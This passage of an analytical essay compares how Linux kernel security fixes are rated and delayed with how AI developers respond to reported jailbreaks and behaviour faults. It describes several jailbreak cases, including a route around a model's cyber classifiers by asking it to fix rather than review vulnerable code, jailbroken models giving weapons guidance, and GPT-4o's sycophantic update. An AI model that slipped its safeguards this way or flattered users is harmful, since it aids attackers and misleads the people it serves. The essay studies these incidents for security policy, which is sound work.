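The sudo bug described earlier shows why careful raters still make mistakes. Apart from reading memory it shouldn't have, the program only changed a single byte to zero and immediately changed it back, so the bug looked harmless. But the exploit depended on the inner workings of the system's memory allocator, which a rater looking at sudo would have had little reason to study.

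*SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a later case on Android phones. An automated testing service reported a memory bug in the Linux kernel, and developers fixed it there in 52 days. The fix took more than a year to reach Android's versions of the kernel, because nobody knew that the bug mattered for security. The bug could give an attacker full control of most Android devices, but Google realised how severe it was, and obtained a CVE number, only after attackers were using it.

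AI has since made it much easier to turn a known flaw into an attack. Anthropic tested two of its models on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and the later Claude Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, OpenAI used its models to build 948 exploits that give a local user full control of a Linux machine, at an average cost of $1,279. Those flaws were newly discovered, but starting from a published fix is presumably easier, since the patch points to the faulty code. People with far less skill can now match the few hours that the search took in 2009.

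### How often an ordinary fix closes a security hole

The 25.7% is the share of known security fixes that looked ordinary at first, not the chance that an ordinary-looking fix is a security fix. Arnold and colleagues drew their sample from the CVE catalogue, so it includes only fixes for bugs that turned out to matter for security and leaves out the thousands that never did. An administrator deciding whether to put off an ordinary-looking fix needs to know the chance that it matters for security, which could be very small even if a quarter of security fixes look ordinary at first.

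Zou and colleagues provide a direct estimate for one kind of bug. They used reports from syzbot, a service that has fed unusual inputs to the Linux kernel since 2017 and reports the resulting errors. Syzbot stops each test at the first error it detects and titles the report after that error. This makes sense for finding bugs, but the first error isn't always the worst. One report was titled as a read because the kernel had read from memory just outside the area it was meant to use. That sounds minor, but an attacker who controlled the neighbouring memory could keep the kernel running past that point, make it overwrite other data, and finally make it run the attacker's code. Developers took almost four months to fix the bug, and it never received a CVE number.

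The researchers counted a bug as high-risk if it could make the kernel write where it shouldn't, jump to an address an attacker could influence, or release memory wrongly. They counted everything else as low-risk, including improper reads and simple warnings. Of 3,267 low-risk reports, they kept those that came with a way to trigger the bug. Among bugs with a fix, they merged duplicates and dropped any that another report had already shown to be high-risk, which left 1,170 in total.

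They then looked for worse consequences in up to three stages. For bugs that already had a fix, they spent up to three hours varying the original trigger, and used the fix to confirm that any new error came from the same bug. Next, they analysed the code for dangerous operations that the bug might reach. Finally, they spent up to four hours per bug on symbolic execution, a technique for finding input values that would make a program reach a given line.

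Of the 1,170 bugs, 183 (15.6%) turned out to be high-risk. Among those 183, 173 allowed an improper write and 42 could let an attacker redirect the kernel to other code. Syzbot had reported 287 of the 1,170 bugs as improper memory reads, and 137 of these (48%) were high-risk, compared with 46 (5%) of the other 883. This fits a rule of thumb in Nossum's guide for distributors, that any bug that can cause an invalid memory access might let a user gain extra privileges. A slightly better rating rule would therefore have caught most of the misrated bugs without treating all 1,170 as urgent.

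A "high-risk" bug here isn't necessarily exploitable. The researchers examined a few of the most promising cases and wrote three working exploits, but they make no claim about the rest. Fixes for Syzbot's bugs are also a poor sample of kernel fixes, because the service looks for crashes and memory errors, which are more dangerous than most faults.

Two other counts cover kernel changes more broadly. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier tool that scanned 54,000 changes and identified 227, about 0.4%, as security fixes. That tool examined only the patches, without running the code, so it probably missed many fixes. *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (Jones, 2024) reports that the team that has assigned the kernel's CVE numbers since February 2024 issued 863 numbers for a run of 16,514 changes in its first months, or 5.2%. Jones is a member of that team.

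| Changes or bugs examined | Number | Share that mattered for security | Standard applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel changes, automated scan | 54,000 | 0.4% | A tool can identify a security bug from the patch alone |
| Kernel changes, manual review (Jones) | 16,514 | 5.2% | Reviewers see a possible security risk |
| Syzbot bugs rated low-risk (Zou and colleagues) | 1,170 | 15.6% | The bug can reach a dangerous memory operation |

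These figures don't directly measure what share of ordinary-looking changes are security fixes that reviewers missed, but they can be combined for a rough estimate. At the rate Jones reports, about 523 of every 10,000 kernel changes fix a possible security hole. If 25.7% of those look ordinary at first, as in 2006 to 2008, then about 134 security fixes are hidden among about 9,600 ordinary-looking changes, which is 1.4%, or one in about 70.

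This estimate combines data from different decades and different definitions of a security bug, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Still, it helps explain why both sides of the argument sound reasonable. Deferring one ordinary fix will almost certainly do no harm, but a backlog of 500 contains about seven unrecognised security holes, any one of which could be enough for an attacker.

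### The kernel's own CVE records

The Linux kernel project became responsible for assigning its own CVE numbers on 13 February 2024. In the team's first full release cycle, three senior developers read every change to the stable kernel and voted on whether it should get a number. A change with three votes got one, and a change with two votes got a second review and a discussion. Jones explains that "any bugfix" in the Linux kernel documentation means any fix relevant to security, so a repair to a broken LED driver, for example, would not qualify. Many people believed that the team intended to number practically every fix, partly because of that phrase.

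*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 14 new kernel CVEs a day, compared with about 84 a year between 2006 and 2018. Impact delay has also become harder to measure, because the team that assigns CVE numbers normally does so only after a fix is in a stable kernel. Some gap between fix and number is now part of the process and need not mean that anyone overlooked the danger.

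The kernel's CVE team at first gave its CVEs no severity scores. Jones calls this "an impossible task", because severity varies between machines and a minor flaw can be one step in a longer attack. The policy has since changed for at least some flaws. In October 2026 the team rated a flaw in the kernel's networking code 9.8 out of 10.

Most CVSS scores have come from outside bodies such as NIST's National Vulnerability Database. Przymus and colleagues tested whether flaws with higher scores get fixed sooner. They studied 6,464 CVEs across six long-term kernel versions, which developers keep repairing for years after release. A flaw can affect several versions and needs a fix in each, so the study had 32,857 dated observations.

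Overall severity was almost unrelated to time to fix. Somers' D, a statistic that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other, was −0.01. None of the individual parts of the CVSS score predicted time to fix much better. The median time to fix was 2,115 days for flaws rated Critical, compared with 1,562 days for flaws rated Low.

The study can't show that severity ratings are useless, or that they do no harm since nobody follows them. This is mainly because it measures time from when a developer introduces the flaw into the code, not from when somebody discovers it. The median across all observations was 1,976 days, or more than five years, and for most of that time presumably nobody knew about the flaw, so a rating could not have sped up the fix. The score also usually arrives after the first fix, because the CVE number does. It could at most influence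 how quickly developers carry the fix over to older versions.

The scores also vary too little to be of much use to developers ranking flaws. More than 95% of the kernel flaws with a CVSS score are rated the same on five measures: the attacker needs local access, the attack is simple, it requires only low privileges, no victim has to do anything, and the damage stays within the same component.

The study also covers the people who write fixes, while Arnold and colleagues were worried about the people who distribute and install them. Kernel developers have long held that security bugs are just bugs, and the results suggest that they work that way. Red Hat's customers were exposed in 2008 because the vendor was waiting for a reason to ship work the kernel developers had already finished. To test whether ranking does harm, a study would have to follow fixes into distributions and onto machines,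 and compare organisations that defer low-rated fixes with those that don't.

Using data from syzbot, Zou and colleagues found that developers took an average of 37 days to fix one kind of memory error if the report described a write and 63 days if it described a read. For another kind, the averages were 29 days for writes and 89 for reads. Patches for improper writes then took an average of 59 days to reach one version of Ubuntu, while patches for warnings took 83. Developers and distributors seem to hurry when a bug looks dangerous, but they judge the danger by the symptom more than by a CVSS score. Some of the difference may have other causes, such as how hard each kind of bug is to fix.

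Assigning a CVE number can also prompt Linux distributions to act on an existing fix. Zou and colleagues requested numbers for 32 fixed bugs they had found to be high-risk. When one of the bugs received its number, Ubuntu, Fedora, Red Hat and Debian all acted immediately, although the patch was already available to them.

Przymus and colleagues found that flaws were fixed faster in newer kernels, with a median time to fix of 1,112 days in version 6.12 and 2,677 days in version 5.4, the oldest they studied. They recommend moving to newer kernels for this reason. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because version 5.4 dates from 2019 and most of its flaws must be at least that old, while version 6.12 also contains recent flaws that developers caught early. The association between kernel version and time to fix was also modest, with a Somers' D of 0.13.

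### Security fixes that are only half finished

Even someone who installs every recognised security fix can remain exposed, because some of those fixes don't fully work. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, searched 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases and found 26 such fixes in the Linux kernel. Of these, 11 left part of the original flaw in place, and the other 15 were wrong or created a new flaw. The problems usually went unnoticed for between 50 and 200 days, but one error, a wrong variable name, lasted 1,564 days.

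Some developers had fixed a symptom but not its cause. Others had understood the cause but overlooked similar code elsewhere, for instance by repairing several file systems and forgetting one. The researchers wrote a program to look for this second mistake and ran it on the fixes for 1,615 kernel CVEs. It found two new cases. In one, developers had added support for a new type of processor by copying old code, but had left out a security fix that every other type had received.

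The other case, a 2015 CVE, matters more for deferral. It concerned digital television drivers that failed to check the length of a message properly. The security fix corrected several drivers and missed others, which maintainers later repaired in an ordinary bug fix with no new CVE number. Anyone who installed only security updates would have received part of the repair, with no sign that it was incomplete. The Linux kernel documentation warns more generally that the solution to a problem is often the sum of many fixes, and that some changes without a CVE number may still be relevant.

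Incomplete fixes also weaken the case for installing everything at once, since a hasty fix can introduce a new vulnerability. In 2017, for example, developers removed a faulty check and introduced a different memory error, which needed its own CVE. The search found only 26 cases over some sixteen years, but it would have missed any fix whose public description lacked words like "incomplete" or "incorrect". Liu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 12% of security fixes in open-source software generally are incomplete.

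### Why distributors don't ship everything

Arnold and colleagues knew that their advice would mean many more updates. They saw restarts as the main obstacle, because installing a new kernel normally requires a reboot, and many administrators want to watch the reboot in case something goes wrong. They proposed hot updates, which replace faulty code in a running kernel without a restart. A system called Ksplice had recently converted many old security patches into hot updates with little or no help from a programmer. They argued that if this worked for all kernel fixes, nobody would need to predict which ones mattered. Arnold had also co-authored the Ksplice work and so had a stake in the remedy, but this doesn't affect the counts of late-recognised bugs.

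Hot updates avoid a restart, but distributors still have to adapt a fix to an older kernel and check that it breaks nothing, and they complain mostly about this work. Many of them keep customers on one stable kernel for years and add as few changes as possible. According to Jones, when the kernel team began to issue its own CVE numbers, distributors objected that the increase in CVEs would overwhelm the people who had to review them. TechSpot (2026) reported that the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release rose in 2026 from about 500 to nearly 2,000, largely because AI systems are finding so many bugs.

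RH-ISAC's *Linux “Copy Fail” Vulnerability Enables Privilege Escalation Across Distributions* dates the public disclosure of Copy Fail, a flaw that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control, to 29 April 2026. The newest kernels already had a fix, but kernels older than version 6.18 did not. On a public security mailing list, sam (2026), a developer for the Gentoo distribution, described trying to adapt the fix to an older kernel, running into internal changes, and not being confident enough to release the result. Gentoo planned to switch off the affected component instead. The distributions had received no advance warning, because the kernel's process doesn't provide one unless the person who reports the flaw chooses to contact them. However, *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (Roovers, 2026) traced a public message mentioning the exposure to a kernel mailing list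 on 26 March, about a month before the disclosure.

That delay occurred because nobody had written a fix for the distributor's kernel, not because of a low severity rating. The distributor would have been exposed even if it had installed every available fix immediately.

Jones reports that some kernel developers bluntly tell the distributors that companies charging for a secure kernel should have been reviewing every stable fix all along. Jones admits to once being content to pick out the fixes with CVE numbers, but now thinks this gave a false sense of security and missed hundreds of relevant fixes. Kees Cook, a kernel security developer quoted by Przymus and colleagues, sees only two options, both of which take a lot of work. An organisation can keep up with the latest stable kernel and make it run, or it can assess every fix against the threats it faces.

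The second option is at least possible, because many kernel fixes are irrelevant to any one system. A distributor can often dismiss a fix quickly by checking whether its kernel includes the affected file. Nossum recommends separate assessments for the worst case, for common configurations, for one distribution's settings and for a single user's machines. The results can differ widely. According to OpenNET, OpenAI's 948 exploits worked on typical Linux distributions, but only 21 of its exploits for gaining full control succeeded in a hardened environment that Google uses for a hacking competition.

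Nossum also rejects two extremes as useless in practice, treating every bug as a security issue until proven otherwise and treating no bug as one. The guide's compromise is to assume the worst when information is missing, but to leave out latent vulnerabilities, which nobody can exploit today but which would become exploitable if other code changed. Leaving them out keeps the list manageable, but somebody then has to remember them when the other code changes, much as an AI developer has to remember a harmless jailbreak when it releases a stronger model.

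Experts still disagree when they score the same flaw. The networking flaw that the kernel team rated 9.8 lets an attacker with no account take over certain servers from elsewhere on the network. According to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026), four vendors scored it between 5.9 and 8.1, and Red Hat published both of those figures in different places. On 29 October 2026, two days after Anthropic announced that its AI model had written a working exploit, neither Ubuntu nor Red Hat had released a fixed kernel. The scores don't explain the missing fixes, because Ubuntu had given the flaw high priority and had no fix, while Amazon, Oracle and SUSE had scored it lower than the kernel team and had already shipped fixes for at least some of their kernels.

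Official rules can add to the problem by giving a single score too much authority. In a reply to Nossum's guide, a contributor to the kernel mailing list who writes as msw argued that the demand for CVSS scores for kernel bugs comes mostly from distributors' customers, because compliance rules treat the score as a measure of risk. Some customers ignore a vendor's lower score if the national database has a higher one, which takes time away from other flaws. The database score is often 9.8 because NIST assumes the worst when details are missing.

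When time is limited, some ranking is better than none. Suppose an administrator has 1,000 fixes waiting, 50 of which are known security fixes. At the rough rate of 1.4%, about 13 of the other 950 are security fixes that nobody has recognised. The administrator can install 100 fixes this month. Installing the 50 known security fixes and any 50 others leaves about 12 security holes open, while installing fixes in order of arrival leaves about 57. If all the holes are equally dangerous, ranking has a large advantage, which disappears only when the administrator has time to install everything.

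The 12 remaining holes do limited harm if the administrator works through the backlog over the following months, but a lot of harm if low-rated fixes go to the back of the queue every time new ones arrive. Fedora 7's users were in the second situation because their distributor never shipped the fix. Models of the best time to patch balance this kind of delay against the risk that an update breaks something, but for the kernel, a simple limit on how long any fix can wait would have prevented the worst cases.

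## What happened after jailbreaks were reported

Outsiders have far less evidence about fixes to deployed AI models than the Linux kernel's records provide about kernel fixes. They have a handful of cases that became public because a researcher complained or a government intervened, and one large test of four companies' models. In the best-documented case, a developer hurried to fix a jailbreak that it considered trivial. In others, jailbreaks with more alarming results apparently went unfixed or came back, and it is hard to tell whether a low severity rating contributed.

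### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later because of US export controls. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, mainly safety classifiers, to keep attackers from using those abilities.

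Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They did find more limited ones. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, the UK institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent.

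Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found another way past the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and described it in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

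According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon took the finding to administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and demanded that Anthropic take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", but gave no details. The export-control letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

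Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the administration's version, which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the next day. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be roughly true. Retraining and testing a classifier presumably takes days at least, so Anthropic could have met a 90-minute deadline only by taking the model down, and it didn't think the finding justified that.

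### The dispute over severity

The government and Anthropic gave the same finding nearly opposite severity ratings. Sacks argued that a jailbreak that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) helped the White House review the finding and concluded that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed. Officials also had reason to fear the capabilities behind those guardrails. On the day Amazon called officials, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's restricted model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during government testing, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

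Anthropic called the finding minor and tested other models to support this. Three less capable models (its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old Claude model, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. On that evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, so it would presumably rate CJS-0, the lowest level on the scale Anthropic published a few weeks later.

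Moussouris went further and said it was not a jailbreak at all, because defenders do this kind of finding, fixing and testing every day. Anthropic chose Moussouris to review the report but did not pay for the opinion, according to an interview in The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes. More than 100 security experts and executives also asked the government to lift its order. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Moussouris, who signed a letter to the Commerce Department, acknowledged that the other signatories had not read Amazon's report. Such letters are therefore better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the jailbreak was.

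The public evidence favours Anthropic on what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, but it is less clear what else the technique could do. The researchers tried it on known and planted vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find, so the results don't show whether the same request would lead Fable 5 to a vulnerability that only a Mythos-level model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

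The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic because it later classed developing exploits as high-risk in its published rules for Fable 5's cyber classifiers. Those rules class fixing simple or already known vulnerabilities as benign, and most of what the model did for Amazon's researchers fell into that category. Anthropic could still call the demonstration minor because every other model it tested could do the same.

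Officials may have been reacting to more than this one report. Several other companies had called them, and Anthropic believed that the government had been told of only one potential jailbreak. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, the White House was also worried that China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised this concern when they discussed the jailbreak. If that concern influenced officials, the order is a poor measure of how severe they thought the jailbreak was.

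Two weeks later, CNAS still considered the severity contested. It recommended that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, set up a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants, and test it on other companies' models. Testing variants could have settled the main open question about Fable 5, whether the technique also worked on harder code. CNAS also proposed grading jailbreaks partly by depth, that is, whether they work in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or an extended task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth.

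### What the fix cost

By 30 June Anthropic had retrained its classifier to block the reported technique, and the government had lifted the controls. Researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is a fair summary, the department's own researchers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the department had considered too weak for public use.

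The jailbreak had reached behaviour inside the safety margin, which was already much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model. A defender and an attacker can ask for the same repair in the same words, so a classifier that blocks the attacker will also block some defenders. The new classifier in effect extended the margin further into ordinary programming, which is why it blocked the extra requests that Anthropic acknowledged.

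When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which answers instead. At launch, at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without a handover, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's announcement of the fix includes no new figure, so readers can't tell from it how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks. Even one extra session in a hundred would be a lot for a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

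Moussouris had predicted this problem in June, writing that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that the prediction had come true, and that most organisations would never qualify for the unrestricted Mythos model. The prediction was half right, because Anthropic did block the reported technique, but only by also blocking harmless work. Moussouris relied on Anthropic's admission and offered no measurements, so how much this slowed defenders is unknown.

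Fixing a low-rated flaw quickly can therefore do more harm than leaving it alone. A stricter classifier inconveniences harmless users every day it stays in place, whereas a Linux update interrupts work only once, when the administrator restarts the machine. If Anthropic was right that attackers could get the same help elsewhere, the jailbreak added almost no exposure for the fix to remove. The fix may still have been worthwhile to Anthropic because it settled the dispute with the government, which brought the product back.

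But if the technique would have worked on harder code, the government was right to insist on a fix, and Anthropic's low rating would have left a dangerous flaw open. Anthropic is best placed to test this and has an obvious stake in the result.

### A resolved jailbreak that worked again

Anthropic has also faced the opposite complaint, that it declared a jailbreak fixed when it was not. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published on 5 December, is a Greek summary of an article in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. In July, a security researcher and collaborators at the CERT Coordination Center described seven jailbreaks of large language models. The jailbroken models gave instructions for making petrol bombs and methamphetamine, and advice on setting up a plant to enrich uranium for weapons. Claude was vulnerable to two of the seven. The researcher reported them to Anthropic, which marked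 them "resolved".

A few days before Anthropic's initial public offering, the researcher retried one of the two jailbreaks, called Inception, and found that exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. The researcher says that even the most basic blocklist should have caught them, and that Anthropic did not answer the reports.

Inception was probably not a new technique. The same centre, CERT/CC, described a jailbreak of that name in a public note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, dated 25 April 2025. It listed Claude among the affected services, along with ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. If this is the same jailbreak, which seems likely given the name and the centre's involvement, Anthropic had known or could have known about it for more than a year and a half.

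This is one researcher's account, and it leaves several explanations open. Anthropic may have closed the report without fixing anything. It may have fixed the jailbreak in one model and then released another model where the jailbreak worked again, which would be a regression. A fix can also leave a small chance that the jailbreak works, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and a persistent tester will eventually succeed. We would need to know which version of Claude the researcher used each time, and how many attempts it took, to tell which explanation is right.

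Any of them would make "resolved" a weaker assurance for a model than for ordinary software. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can point to the change and add a test that fails if the fault returns. A model's developer can do something similar by saving the reported prompts and running them against every new release, which costs very little. If Claude failed repeatedly on the same prompts, Anthropic either wasn't running this check or wasn't acting on the result. A blocklist would be a much weaker fix, because an attacker could get around it by changing a few words.

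It's unclear whether a severity rating played any part. The CJS scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it would not apply to petrol bombs or drugs. A developer that judged these outputs by capability gain could reasonably give most of them a low priority, since recipes for petrol bombs are easy to find. Advice on enriching uranium sounds worse, although how much worse depends on its detail and accuracy. But a low priority would explain why Anthropic openly put off a fix, not why it told the researcher that the matter was closed.

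### An unanswered report to xAI

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper, of the MATS research programme, emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak of its model. The report included screenshots of several extremely harmful responses, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. Barton-Cooper used the address the company gives for reporting faults in its models and received only an automated reply.

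Almost any severity scale would put this jailbreak near the top, because it was broad and its output was about as dangerous as a model's output can be. The report therefore probably went unanswered because nobody qualified assessed it, or because somebody did and chose not to reply, rather than because it was rated low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage both replies and high ratings.

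The silence also doesn't prove that the jailbreak still works, because a company can retrain a classifier without telling the person who reported the problem. An outsider has to keep testing the model to find out, and may risk a ban because deliberately seeking harmful output breaks the developers' usage rules.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

A broader test in July 2026 suggests that xAI's safeguards had serious weaknesses nine months after Barton-Cooper's email. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, ran the same attacks against four leading models under identical conditions. It published the results in a technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and an announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

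FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and used software to recombine them. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts helped choose, running several hundred thousand prompts in all. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one domain.

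They then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. In essence,

cost to find one = cost of testing one combination ÷ share of combinations that are universal.

If each test cost $2 and one combination in 20 was universal, an attacker would spend $40 on average. When a search finds no universal combinations, their share can't be calculated, but an upper limit can be estimated. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, a common rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would succeed. An attacker would then need more than 330 attempts on average, which gives a minimum average cost.

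| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreak found? | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | Yes | $58 for one that worked in every domain; $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Yes | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | No | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | No | More than $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and does little beyond running it. A real attacker would have to build something similar, which would raise the cost, but could lower it by learning from each attempt. For some models, expert guidance produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Some of the building blocks that worked came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI estimates that anyone could find them in about fifteen minutes.

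The two clean results deserve some caution. FAR.AI warns that finding no universal jailbreak in this test does not certify a model as secure, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that a universal jailbreak found elsewhere got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. In April, the UK AI Security Institute took only six hours to find a universal jailbreak in the earlier GPT-5.5, according to CNAS. If Anthropic or OpenAI were already among FAR.AI's clients, their safeguards may have had an advantage against attacks of this style. That would not explain why the other two failed against fairly simple attacks.

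Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack, and other developers were already using defences against each class. This resembles the case of Fedora 7, which never shipped a kernel fix that already existed. FAR.AI drew on the other developers' defences to write its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand.

But Fedora could have adapted the kernel developers' code, whereas Google cannot install Anthropic's classifier. It would have to collect its own examples, train its own classifier, pay for the computing power to run it on every request, and accept that the classifier will sometimes block harmless users. According to FAR.AI, the strongest safeguards in the test took more than a year of steady investment. A developer that lacks them may have spent less on safeguards from the start, rather than postponed any particular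 fix.

Differences this large also affect what a fix to one model achieves. Someone who wants help with a weapon and fails with Fable 5 can try Grok, so the public's exposure depends heavily on the least protected model that is capable enough for the purpose. The Fable 5 fix could therefore burden harmless users and still do little to stop attackers. But a weakly protected model can't help with what it isn't able to do, so strong safeguards matter most on a model that can do something no other model can. This is why the government cared about the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos.

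FAR.AI's test covered a single point in time, so it couldn't show how long any of the weaknesses had existed. FAR.AI plans to test new models as they come out. If it also repeated the old attacks on the same models at regular intervals, outsiders could begin to see how quickly each developer fixes a known weakness.

### Missing figures on time to fix

No developer publishes how long it takes to fix jailbreaks at each level of severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that neither policymakers nor the public can see how quickly companies respond. Outsiders therefore can't compare the severity of jailbreaks with their time to fix, even as crudely as Przymus and colleagues did using severity scores for Linux kernel flaws. Among the cases above, only Fable 5's has public dates for both the report and a working fix, and in that case the government forced the developer to move quickly.

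Without these figures, any explanation for a missing fix is usually a guess. The developer may have rated the jailbreak as low severity and put off fixing it. It may have tried to fix the jailbreak but found no way that didn't block too many harmless requests. Or the report may never have reached anyone able to act on it, as probably happened at xAI. Requiring developers to fix low-rated jailbreaks sooner would help only where the rating caused the delay, and it could make matters worse where the only available fix blocks too many harmless requests.

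A developer's internal records could help distinguish between these explanations. If ratings cause the delays, the records should show that the developer fixed high-rated jailbreaks much faster than low-rated ones. If technical difficulty is the main cause, some high-rated jailbreaks should have stayed open just as long as low-rated ones. If reports get lost, many should have no rating. The records would also need to include later retests, because the Inception case suggests that a jailbreak may not stop working on the date the developer closes the report.

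No public case is a clear equivalent of the sudo bug. An equivalent would be a jailbreak that a developer rated low, put off fixing, and later discovered was dangerous. The lack of an example is only weak evidence that this rarely happens, since outsiders would seldom find out. Developers don't normally publish their original ratings, and non-disclosure agreements keep many researchers quiet. The public cases are also a skewed sample, because nobody has a reason to complain about a jailbreak that a developer fixes promptly and quietly.

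Even complete figures on time to fix would not measure the harm that a jailbreak allows each day. Developers can partly estimate that harm by searching their logs for other people using the same technique. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If it deletes the data after that, it would still have logs for the whole period when it fixes a jailbreak in two weeks. If it defers the fix for 90 days, the logs from the first two months would be gone by the time of the fix, so it would have the least complete evidence of misuse for the jailbreaks left open longest.

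The US government may soon have better information than the public. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards with them for independent testing. It also promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class. Officials could use the notices to work out how long each fix took. They would learn little about jailbreaks that Anthropic had rated low, because it promised to notify them only of significant ones.

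## Behaviour faults that later proved to be safety faults

Faults unrelated to jailbreaks may include a better counterpart to the sudo bug. Developers often handle these faults as ordinary quality complaints, but for a few they have published enough to estimate the impact delay.

### GPT-4o's flattery

When OpenAI began to roll out its flattering update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company had trained the update partly on a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

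OpenAI reported on 2 May that, before the launch, some of its expert testers had worried about the model's tone and style, and some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of these results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

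OpenAI's safety tests were unlikely to stop the launch. The tests that could block a model mostly covered harm by malicious users, but this model could harm a well-meaning user by fuelling anger or urging an impulsive decision. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while and was researching emotional reliance, but it had not turned this work into a test that new models had to pass.

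In its first account, on 29 April, OpenAI treated the model's flattery as a personality fault. It acknowledged that such conversations could cause distress but mentioned no safety risk. It named the safety concerns in its second account, three days later. The company had realised by 27 April that the model was misbehaving, so the impact delay was about five days, or at least eight if counted from the testers' doubts. This might not have counted as a late recognition by the two-week standard that Arnold and colleagues used for the kernel.

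OpenAI didn't defer the fix either, and the full rollback took only around 24 hours. The more harmful delay probably came earlier, when the company knew sycophancy was a risk but had no launch test for it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long that period lasted.

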